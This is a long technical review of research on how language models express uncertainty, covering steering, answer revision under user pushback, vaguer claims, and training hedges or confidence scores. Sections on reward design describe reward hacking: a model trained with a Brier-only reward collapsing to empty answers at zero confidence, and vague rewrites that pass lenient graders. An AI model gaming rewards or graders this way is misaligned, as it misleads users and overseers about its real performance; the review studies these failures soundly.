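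The choice of questions matters because the accuracy gain might disappear on ordinary ones. On the poster, the smaller model evaluated itself in only 1% of the English mathematics cases without steering, and in 16% with it. Vitenko's model, of about the same size, wrote about 13 doubtful paragraphs per answer on a sample of almost entirely GSM8K questions. Hegde may have defined self-evaluation narrowly, or may have picked cases in which the model was not about to check its work. If the accuracy figures come from cases picked that way, they show what doubt does for a model that has skipped its checks.

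### Holding an answer when the user objects

Doubt can also come from the user. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions, replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and recorded the final answer. Lee calls a change from right to wrong "caving" and a change from wrong to right "correction". The Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off, but their replies varied in length, so the study shows how doubt affects their answers with and without room to think.

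Lee tried to make Qwen3-4B stick to its answers by steering it with a vector built from the difference between right answers it had kept and right answers it had abandoned. Steering lowered the rate at which the model abandoned right answers from 6.1% to 0%, but it also lowered the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. Random vectors had no consistent effect. A study that reported only the retention of right answers, which rose from 93.9% to 100%, would have counted this as a complete success, although the model had merely almost stopped changing its answers.

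In that test, the model had to give its final answer immediately after the objection, without reasoning, so the test shows what happens when doubt can't lead to further computation. In a separate experiment without steering, Lee let the same model write a reply first.

| Maximum length of reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
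| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The objection contained no information about the question, so the model must have found the corrections through its own further work. Whether that helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the correction rate and k the caving rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

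This is positive when a is below the break-even accuracy, c / (c + k). With short replies, the break-even accuracy is 12.3 / (12.3 + 8.4), or about 59%. The model started at 65.8%, so the objection slightly lowered its accuracy. With long replies, the break-even point rises to 76%, and the same objection improved accuracy. A model that is nearly always right therefore has little to gain from being made less sure.

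Lee found some evidence that caving and correction become more separate when a model reasons at length. With short replies, a probe trained only to predict which wrong answers the model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon. With long replies, adding the probe to the model's initial confidence did not improve the prediction. A vector might therefore reduce caving without reducing correction in a model that reasons at length, but Lee did not steer Qwen3-4B with long replies. Lee did steer OLMo-2 7B with replies of up to 256 tokens, and the vector did no better than a random one. In Cheng and colleagues' results, repairs and new mistakes rose and fell together, which suggests that long reasoning doesn't fully separate caving from correction.

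Lee also tried steering Qwen3-4B to hold its answer only when a probe judged the answer to be right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Using the true answers to decide when to steer raised it by 6.9 points.

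## Making a claim less specific instead of hedging it

The methods described so far mostly try to change how sure a claim sounds without changing the claim itself. Some researchers instead recommend that an unsure model make a less specific claim that it can state without hedging, such as "in the 1860s" rather than "probably 1867".

Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened. It assigns accurate probabilities of 0.40 to 1867, 0.70 to 1865 through 1869, and 0.95 to the 1860s. The last column shows how often a listener who must write down a single year would be right if they chose at random from the years in the answer.

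| Answer | Chance that it is true | Years ruled out in the century | Chance of writing down the right year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1867" | 40% | 99 | 40% |
| "Between 1865 and 1869" | 70% | 95 | 14% |
| "In the 1860s" | 95% | 90 | 9.5% |

Vaguer answers are true more often, but they leave out the model's best guess. A listener who hears "in the 1860s" can't tell that the model gives 1867 a much higher probability than a typical year in that decade.

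A hedged year, such as "possibly 1867", gives the most likely date but no range. If it is wrong, the listener can't tell whether the bridge opened a year earlier or fifty years later. Someone who only wants to know whether the bridge was open by 1870 would be better off with "in the 1860s". "In the 1860s, most likely 1867" gives both the range and the likely year, though it is longer and brings back a hedge.

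*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* argues against hedges partly because their meaning is unclear to readers. Even "an 80% chance" could describe how sure the model is or how often such answers are right. Hedges also cause trouble for software that takes a model's answer as input. An unhedged claim that gives only a decade, such as the 1860s, avoids these problems, but it doesn't tell readers how sure the model is of the decade. They may even assume the model knows the year and is just rounding.

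### Rewriting an answer to cover more possibilities

The method in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* finds out what else the model might have said, then writes a claim broad enough to include some of those alternatives. It has four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B answers the same question 100 times.
2. GPT-4o lists the distinct answers, and the method counts how many of the 100 replies match each one.
3. Starting with the most common answer, the method adds others to form larger and larger sets, which cover 20 of the replies, then 30, and so on up to 100.
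4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits every answer inside the set and, as far as possible, none outside it.

The third step adds answers to the set in order of their similarity to the top answer. If the top answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, then 2019 is added before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. Sets built by frequency alone tend to be hard to describe in one sentence.

The prompt for the fourth step presents the set of answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without that framing, GPT-4o often ignored the wrong answers. In the prompt's example, a person thinks the best footballer ever is Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff, so the vaguer claim is that the best footballer comes from South America.

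When asked where Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv. The second version of the answer was a major cultural and historical centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and the third widened the area to all of Ukraine.

### Setting the threshold

To choose how many of the 100 replies a claim should cover, the method uses a procedure called Learn-Then-Test on a separate set of questions with known answers. For each possible threshold λ, the procedure tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above a tolerated level ε, and it accepts λ only if it can reject that hypothesis.

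As an invented example, suppose the tolerated error rate is 30% and there are 200 calibration questions. One threshold gives 45 wrong answers (22.5%). If its true error rate were 30%, a result that good would occur only about 1% of the time, so the threshold passes at the 5% level. Another gives 52 wrong answers (26%). A threshold with a true error rate of 30% would do that well about 12% of the time, so this one fails. Testing many thresholds at once requires a stricter level for each.

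The resulting guarantee is

P(error rate at λ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted risk that the calibration questions were misleading. The guarantee covers the average over new questions of the same kind, so any single answer can still be wrong. If the new questions are harder than the calibration questions, it no longer holds.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. The grader accepts any answer that is consistent with the reference, however general. Its instructions list "Somebody wrote it" as an acceptable answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A model could therefore satisfy the guarantee with uninformative answers, so specificity needs to be measured alongside the error rate.

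The measure in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* is the negative logarithm of how probable the claim was before anyone made it:

informativeness = −ln p(claim | context)

If every year in the century were equally likely for the bridge, the exact year would score 4.6, the five-year span 3.0 and the decade 2.3. A separate model estimates these probabilities for real claims. The researchers first replace people's names with "PersonX" so that the estimate reflects how common such a fact is in general, not the model's information about that person.

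### Results on SimpleQA and Natural Questions

On both question sets, the error rate on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range, while the claims became steadily less informative as they covered more replies. A simpler method, asking Llama to rewrite its answer until it reached the required confidence, gave much less control and often produced claims with little information.

The paper plots these trade-offs as curves and gives few exact values, but it reports that the method lets a small model beat GPT-4o on SimpleQA. GPT-4o's published accuracy there is 38.2%. If the comparison uses that figure, it is unfair, because GPT-4o had to name the exact person, place or date, while the small model got credit for any true generalisation.

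The comparison with abstention has a similar problem. The vaguer claims were much more accurate on SimpleQA, and abstaining did not steadily improve accuracy on Natural Questions, but the same setting means different things for the two methods. At 60%, for example, the abstaining model declines 60% of the questions, while the rewritten claims cover an average of 60% of the sampled replies. Exact answers to 40% of the questions can carry a very different amount of information from vague answers to all of them, and the accuracy curves don't account for this.

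GPT-4o has more knowledge than the small model whose answers it rewrites. Although the prompt includes an instruction not to correct the beliefs it summarises, some of its vaguer claims may also be true because GPT-4o used its own knowledge of the answer.

### A model trained to do the rewriting

Sampling 100 replies for every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 3,770 of the rewrites. Given a claim and a required level of confidence, from "would guess" to "certain", the trained model rewrites the claim to match that level in one step. It edits finished claims rather than writing vaguer answers from the start.

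They tested it on individual claims from biographies. Three versions, each trained differently, all raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported and followed the requested level better than the untrained model did.

The printed examples show what some of that improvement consists of.

| Original claim | Version at the "confident" level |
|---|---|
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | Kadegaon is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
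| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals | The number he played is a positive integer |
| Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954 | No information about his birthdate is available |
| Zia Fatehabadi used the "radif" in his ghazals | The radif is a traditional feature of ghazals in classical Urdu poetry |

The first rewrite is what the method is supposed to produce. The second is true of anyone who has played at all. The third makes a new claim about what information exists, which could easily be false, so it isn't a vaguer version of the original. The fourth no longer mentions the poet. A test that checks only whether claims are true would score the second and fourth as highly as the first.

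### Editing long answers claim by claim

In a long answer, each claim may need its own level of detail. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split each answer into short claims and have the model rate its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates its confidence in those too. The method keeps the most specific version above a confidence threshold and drops the claim if none qualifies. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

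They measure the information in a claim by how many things of the same type it fits:

I = 1 − ln(number that fit the claim) / ln(number in total)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. These counts give "born in London" an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" a score of 0.28. By this measure, replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, even if the reader wanted to know the city.

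The measure allows a fairer comparison because it shows how many errors remain when two methods keep the same amount of information. Across GPT-5.2 and four open-weight models, making doubtful claims vaguer did better than deleting them, reducing the area under the curve of errors against retained information by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions on 38 subjects.

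Editing the answers also worked better than telling the model, before it wrote, to match its level of detail to its certainty. When both methods kept the same amount of information, editing left a share of unsupported claims that was 12.0 points lower on biographies and 9.6 points lower on LongFact. For GPT-5.2 on LongFact, the difference was only 1.7 points, so a plain instruction may sometimes work nearly as well. Human and model judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals, by a margin that varied with the model.

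In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) described a simpler method that keeps each claim, replaces it with one vaguer version, or leaves it out. A scoring system estimates how well the available evidence supports each version. If the evidence shows that two countries signed an agreement in Geneva but doesn't give the year, the method can drop the year and keep the city.

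To score the result, they give each supported claim 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its vaguer form. An omitted claim gets 0, an unsupported one gets −1, and the final score is the average. For the bridge, stating the year would earn 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 on average, while stating the decade would earn 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.52. Stating the year would be better only if its probability were above 0.76.

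The method uses two thresholds, one for the original claim and one for the vaguer version. Calibration on a separate set of questions chooses the highest-scoring pair of thresholds that keeps a cautious estimate of the share of unsupported claims below 10%. The table shows the results for the 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. The number of vaguer claims is calculated from the published rates.

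| Treatment | Claims left in | Made vaguer | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,705 | 0 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold each whole answer | 7,365 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Three options, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | about 2,110 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Three options, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | about 260 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
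| Three options, chosen with the true labels | 11,056 | about 250 | 100% | 0.936 |

Most of the gain came from deleting claims. Deletion alone raised the score from 0.846 to 0.902, and letting the method make claims vaguer as well added only 0.011. The calibrated method made about 2% of the claims vaguer and removed about 5%.

Vagueness seems to have contributed so little because most of the vaguer claims were still unsupported. GPT-5.4's answers contained about 900 unsupported claims, and the evidence supported the vaguer version of only about 250 of them (last row). A longer series of vaguer versions, like the one Goren and colleagues use, might produce supported versions of some of the other 650.

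Smaller tests on HotpotQA, with 140 test questions for each model, compared only fixed thresholds, calibrated thresholds and the ideal choice. With GPT-5.4, calibration raised the score from 0.596 to 0.862, while the share of supported claims fell from 98.3% to 97.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score rose from 0.708 to 0.930. Based on the published figures, the unedited answers would have scored about 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fixed thresholds therefore made both models' answers worse by this measure, because they removed so many good claims or made them less specific.

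Huang and colleagues warn that someone could use this kind of editing to make a weak system look trustworthy just by making its answers vague. In the bridge example, a model that always answers with the decade is right 95% of the time, so on accuracy alone it would beat a model that gives the exact year and is right 90% of the time. They therefore recommend reporting how much detail the edited answers keep, along with the share of claims that the evidence supports.

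Another way to avoid losing detail is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer without changing it. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses training examples that give the full answer, followed by a list of its uncertain claims, so the reader still sees the model's best guess.

### Whether asking for hedges costs detail

These methods deliberately make claims less detailed. Simply telling a model to express doubt might do the same unintentionally, since the model can leave out a date instead of saying it is unsure of it.

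The best evidence comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, who counted the claims in long answers from two small models. One prompt simply asked for the answer, and the other also told the model to express uncertainty about anything unfamiliar. They report the number of wrong claims and the share of unhedged claims that were right, from which one can work out the number of right claims:

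right claims = wrong claims × share right / (1 − share right)

The table gives average numbers of unhedged claims per answer. WildHallu asks about subjects from real chatbot conversations, and ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions.

| Questions and model | Right claims, plain prompt | Right claims, hedging prompt | Wrong claims, plain prompt | Wrong claims, hedging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
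| LongFact, Mistral-7B | 28.4 | 14.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| LongFact, Llama3-8B | 43.9 | 22.3 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| ASQA, Mistral-7B | 9.9 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| ASQA, Llama3-8B | 13.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| WildHallu, Mistral-7B | 20.8 | 15.9 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| WildHallu, Llama3-8B | 18.1 | 12.2 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Biographies, Mistral-7B | 17.7 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 22.3 |
| Biographies, Llama3-8B | 22.0 | 17.4 | 20.4 | 14.9 |

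On LongFact and ASQA, the hedging prompt halved the number of correct claims. The loss was much smaller on biographies, where Mistral kept nearly all of its correct claims. Accuracy rose slightly in every row because wrong claims fell by a larger proportion, so reporting only accuracy would have shown an improvement.

The count excludes hedged claims, so some of the missing claims may still be in the answers. This probably explains only a small part of the loss. In *UNCLE* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked models for long answers that covered specified facts, such as a film's director and release date. With a similar plain instruction, Llama3-8B expressed doubt about only 1.1% of the facts it didn't know, and Mistral-7B about 2.2%. Models that hedge so rarely are unlikely to have hedged half of their correct claims on LongFact.

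When the models in *LoGU* expressed doubt, it was often broad. In biographies, a typical sentence said that there was no detailed information about a person's early life. One such sentence can replace separate claims about a birthplace, a birth date and a school.

Something other than the request for hedges may have caused the loss. The hedging prompt also reworded the task, for example by telling the model to "write a biography for a specific entity", and the reworded prompt wasn't tested without the request. Instructions unrelated to hedging can also remove a lot of detail. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) compared ordinary answers with answers written under small restrictions on wording or format, and found that the restricted answers kept only 49.8% of the original factual claims on average. When models were told to avoid bullet points, their answers kept 89% of the length but only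 58% of the claims. The test used just eight prompts per model, and two ordinary answers to the same prompt would also differ in some of their claims. Still, *LoGU* found a similar loss of about half on LongFact, so adding an instruction may matter more than what the instruction is about.

In *UNCLE*, adding ten example answers with hedges lowered the share of known facts that Llama3-8B stated correctly from 81.6% to 75.8%, but raised Mistral-7B's share slightly, from 78.9% to 79.8%. Every prompt in that comparison asked for uncertainty, so it doesn't show how asking for uncertainty at all affects that share.

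Nobody appears to have measured whether the claims that remain after such an instruction are vaguer than before. *LoGU* counts "born in 1867" and "born in the 1860s" as one correct claim each. Its counts also come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and there seems to be no similar before-and-after count for the leading models of 2026. Someone could test whether claims become vaguer by applying the information score from Goren and colleagues to answers written with a plain prompt, a hedging prompt and an equally long prompt about something else.

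## Training a model to hedge without changing its answers

Training can make hedging permanent, with no need to add a prompt or steering vector on each run, but it can also permanently change the model's answers. Researchers have tried to protect the answers by training a model on its own replies with hedges added, by rewriting replies after the model finishes them, and by designing rewards that don't favor wrong answers.

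### Adding hedges to the model's own answers

Eikema and colleagues call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It turns a model's own replies to 5,654 PopQA questions into training examples:

1. The model answers each question ten times, with each reply drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities.
2. A second model checks how many of the other nine replies contradict each one. The share that don't is the confidence in that reply.
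3. A fixed table converts the confidence into a hedge, from "impossible" (0 to 0.1) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) to "certain" (above 0.9).
4. The hedge goes into the reply, and the model trains on the result.

Suppose the ten replies about *Anything Else* name Woody Allen six times, Noah Baumbach three times and someone else once. Each Allen reply matches five of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.56 and its hedge is "likely". Each Baumbach reply has a confidence of 0.22 and the hedge "unlikely", and the remaining reply has a confidence of 0 and the hedge "impossible".

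The method never uses the correct answers, so it aims at faithfulness, not calibration.

Eikema and colleagues tried two places for the hedge. In one version, another language model inserts it into the sentence, often at the start, as in "It is likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*." In the other, the hedge is a short sentence after the original reply, as in "Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*. It is likely."

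### Why the answers should stay the same

The argument for the method is that adding hedges to a set of replies doesn't change how often each name appears in it. Let Y be a random reply, f(Y) the same reply with its hedge, and n a function that extracts the claim. If adding the hedge never alters the claim, then

n(f(y)) = n(y) for every reply y

so the claims in the hedged replies have the same distribution as the claims in the originals. In the example, the names split 6/3/1 before and after. A hedge in a separate sentence satisfies this condition automatically, but a woven hedge satisfies it only if the rewriting model changes nothing else.

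The argument holds even when the hedge comes first. A model that learned the example perfectly would open with "likely" 60% of the time and then name Allen, open with "unlikely" 30% of the time and then name Baumbach, and so on. The names would still split 6/3/1. But in Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto's experiments, the researchers chose the opening phrase, so it didn't depend on the answer the model was about to give.

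However, the argument applies to the training data, which the trained model only imitates. Training uses at most about 56,500 examples, and the model must then hedge its answers to new questions. Training also changes parameters that the model uses for everything else.

The training data may not contain answers in the same proportions as the model's own replies either. Eikema and colleagues balanced the examples across ten confidence bands. If they did this by dropping replies from the fullest bands, some names would appear less often in the training data than in the model's replies.

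Even perfect imitation could change the answer a user sees, because many systems always choose the most probable next word instead of sampling. Eikema and colleagues' main tests of faithfulness do the same. Suppose a model names one director 35% of the time and 13 others 5% of the time each. With woven hedges, it should open 35% of its replies with "It is somewhat doubtful that" and 65% with "It is impossible that". Choosing the more probable opening leads to "impossible" and then to one of the 13 rarer names, whereas the original model would have given the 35% name. Putting the hedge after the answer avoids this problem.

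### Faithfulness, accuracy and answer shift

The table shows the results for OLMo2 13B, using the plain prompt throughout. For faithfulness, 0.5 means an uninformative tone.

| Measure and questions | Before training | Hedge woven in | Hedge after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness, Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness, TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
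| Accuracy, PopQA | 23.6% | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| Accuracy, Natural Questions | 44.7% | 41.4% | 41.1% |
| Accuracy, TriviaQA | 66.1% | 65.7% | 64.9% |

Training improved faithfulness far more than the hedging prompt did, whose best score was 0.60. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Most of these losses are small enough to be due to chance, but the two on Natural Questions amount to 31 and 34 questions out of 932 and are probably real.

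Putting the hedge before the answer can't be the main cause of those two losses, because the version with the hedge after the answer lost slightly more. The training itself is a more likely cause, since all the examples came from PopQA and none from Natural Questions. A control would be to train the same model on the same replies without hedges. If accuracy fell by as much, the hedges would not be the cause.

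PopQA gives slight support to the idea that choosing the most probable opening leads to rare names. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 1.7 points when hedges were woven into the answer and by 0.5 points when they came after it. But the pattern reversed on the other two datasets, so any effect is probably small.

In both trained versions, answer shift stayed close to the baseline, and it was smaller than the shift from the hedging prompt when the hedge came after the answer. This is good evidence that training left most answers on PopQA unchanged, but there is no such test on Natural Questions, where accuracy fell most. The measure also uses sampled replies, so it would miss changes that appear only when the model always chooses the most probable word.

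A reader might still think many claims had changed. With woven hedges, the model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its PopQA replies, which most people would read as a denial. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would convey the same low confidence without seeming to deny the answer. The method doesn't seem to depend on particular words, since a model trained with a different set of hedges scored 0.80 on PopQA.

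### Hedging before or after the answer

In all three models that Eikema and colleagues trained, hedges placed after the answer tracked confidence less well than hedges woven into it. The difference was largest in Tülu3 8B, where hedges after the answer scored 0.59, no better than the hedging prompt, and woven hedges scored 0.71. The lower scores are surprising because a model that has already written its answer has more information about how sure to be.

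A third version of OLMo2 13B has a small added network that reads the question and the finished answer and outputs a number for confidence. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, higher than either kind of hedge, so missing information probably isn't why the hedges scored lower.

Eikema and colleagues suggest that woven hedges are easier to learn because they read more naturally. The scoring may also explain part of the difference. When the hedge came after the answer, 196 of the 932 replies scored below 0.5, compared with 50 when it was woven in. In 72% of those 196, the hedge was "impossible" or "almost impossible". A reply such as "Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. It is impossible." states the claim flatly and then contradicts it. The judge model may have rated such replies as confident based on the first sentence alone.

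Numerical scores show the expected pattern. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence as a percentage and tested it with the score before and after the answer. Putting the answer first lowered the calibration error, averaged over five question sets, from 17.7 points to 10.8 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.67. A number also avoids the awkward wording that may have hurt the hedges.

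### Rewriting a finished answer

A model's replies can also be edited without changing the model itself. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* takes one reply and estimates its confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled replies. It corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, finds the five hedges in a prepared list that are closest to the corrected estimate, and has another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrite the reply to match.

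Using agreement between samples as the signal reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% on the three question sets. The hedges still only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, although rewriting raised the AUROC range from 0.50–0.61 to 0.59–0.66.

The answering model can't change its answer under this method, but the editor might change it by correcting a mistake from its own knowledge, adding a detail or dropping the claim. Dropping the claim is a real risk because the range of expressions behind the list extends to "I have no idea". If the editor turned "Bryan Elsley directed it" into "I have no idea who directed it", the models that rate tone would give the new reply low confidence, as intended, and the lost answer could be mistaken for successful hedging.

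The check on meaning might not catch a rewrite that drops the name. It uses a language-inference model that gives full marks when the original and rewritten replies agree and half marks when neither implies nor contradicts the other, so such a rewrite could still earn half marks. By this measure, the method preserved content about as well as a simpler rewrite without the list of hedges. A more direct test would be whether the rewritten answers were right as often as the originals, but the study doesn't report this.

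### When a reward for honest confidence favours wrong answers

The methods so far add hedges to existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* by Band, Li and colleagues (2024) is an early example for long answers. According to Eikema and colleagues, its method first trains a model on summaries of its own sampled answers, then uses reinforcement learning to match the hedges to how often the claims are right.

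A reward for accurate confidence can have a bad side effect if the model also chooses the answer. Let p be the probability that an answer is right and c the confidence the model states. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, or (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The average reward is then

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

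The first term on the right is zero when c = p, so honest confidence gives the highest reward for any given answer. The remaining term, −p(1 − p), depends on which answer the model gives. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets −0.24, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0. A model could therefore raise its reward by giving a nonsense answer and stating that the answer is wrong.

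Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding one point for a correct answer. The average reward with honest confidence becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which always rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most.

The same fix can fail with another common penalty, the logarithmic score, which is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With honest confidence and one point for correctness, the average reward is

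p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, this is 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25, or about −0.31, while a certainly wrong answer still earns 0.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty only | Brier penalty plus a point for correctness | Logarithmic penalty plus a point for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

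Under the logarithmic version, nonsense earns more than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness narrows this range but never removes it. To remove it, the bonus would have to be at least as large as the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong at the same stated confidence, c. For the Brier score, that extra penalty is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0.

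The combined Brier reward also discourages abstention. If the grader counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer with zero confidence, that response earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right does better. But the reward can favor vague answers over specific ones. With a lenient grader, "in the 1860s" is more likely to be marked correct than "1867", so it earns more.

One possible drawback is that the reward gives the model less incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the reward, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in both cases.

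### Accuracy with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with that answer and states its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for correctness alone. The table shows accuracy on questions like those used in training and average accuracy on other question sets.

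| Model and training questions | Test questions | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Other sets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| OLMo2 7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16.4% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
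| OLMo2 7B, HotpotQA | Other sets | 47.8% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.1% | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Other sets | 62.8% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because both kinds of training teach the model to answer better. On familiar questions, the Brier penalty lowered accuracy slightly in all four cases, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. On other questions, accuracy was higher with the penalty in two cases and lower in two. The penalty also cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 37 points to 3 on HotpotQA and from 26 to 10 on mathematics.

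These figures are weak evidence of whether the models kept their answers, because the two versions of each model were trained separately. Unlike Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, this training rewards better answers, so it is meant to change them.

Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it with only the Brier reward. Its accuracy dropped to 0%. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect.

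The logarithmic version of the combined reward failed in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one or answer −1 with zero confidence. It was right 34.4% of the time when trained with the Brier version, but the logarithmic version led it to answer −1 nearly every time, and it was never right. Under the logarithmic version, a guess with a 34% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average, even with accurately stated confidence, which is less than the model gets for answering −1.

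Accuracy did not collapse this way on HotpotQA, where it was 59.5% with the logarithmic version and 62.1% with the Brier version. The game's instructions stated that the model could answer −1 with zero confidence, but on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover such a strategy itself. A model therefore won't necessarily learn the behaviour that the reward formula favours.

One variant lost accuracy for a different reason. Damani and colleagues trained a model on 500 worked analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects averaged 43.8%, against 50.9% without that step. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so the model could still produce most of the lost answers.

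### Training only the confidence score

If training affects only the confidence score, a model can't get a higher reward by giving a worse answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains a model this way. The model first writes an answer, which the training treats as fixed text. It then adds a confidence score from 0 to 10, and only the score earns a reward. The reward is logarithmic, but the problem described above doesn't arise, because the answer's probability of being correct, p, is already settled when the model chooses its confidence, c.

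The table gives the results on TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% | 63.1% | 34.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 65.0% | 27.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.9% | 41.9% | 53.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4% | 52.8% | 36.2 | 13.0 |
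| Gemma 2 9B | 66.9% | 68.3% | 32.1 | 9.2 |

Separating the answering step from the scoring step removes any reward for changing the answers, but it can't guarantee that they stay the same, because training on the score changes parameters that the model also uses to write answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues write that the separation ensures that training won't affect the correctness of the answers. In their study, accuracy moved by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, which may be mostly chance, and they don't count how many answers changed. Using the original model for answers and the trained one only for scores would rule out any change, but would require running two versions.

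Damani and colleagues tried a similar restriction with the Brier reward, training the model only on its analysis and confidence, not on its reasoning or answer. Accuracy was 62.0% with this restriction and 0% without it. The calibration error was 8 points, compared with 3 for the combined reward.

*ConfTuner* also trains the confidence score, but without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, the method reads the probability qᵢ that it gives to each possible score i from 0 to 100. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

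Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to say 90% or 20%, the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.04, or about 0.43. Shifting probability from 90% to 20% lowers the loss. Over many questions, the model does best by stating the score closest to its true chance of being right. Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 training questions from HotpotQA, with one answer to each.

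The next table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points. StrategyQA questions require unstated reasoning steps, and TruthfulQA questions tend to lead people into common mistakes.

| Model | HotpotQA | GSM8K | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −4.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −3.2 | +1.4 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | +1.0 | −2.4 | −5.7 | +5.4 |

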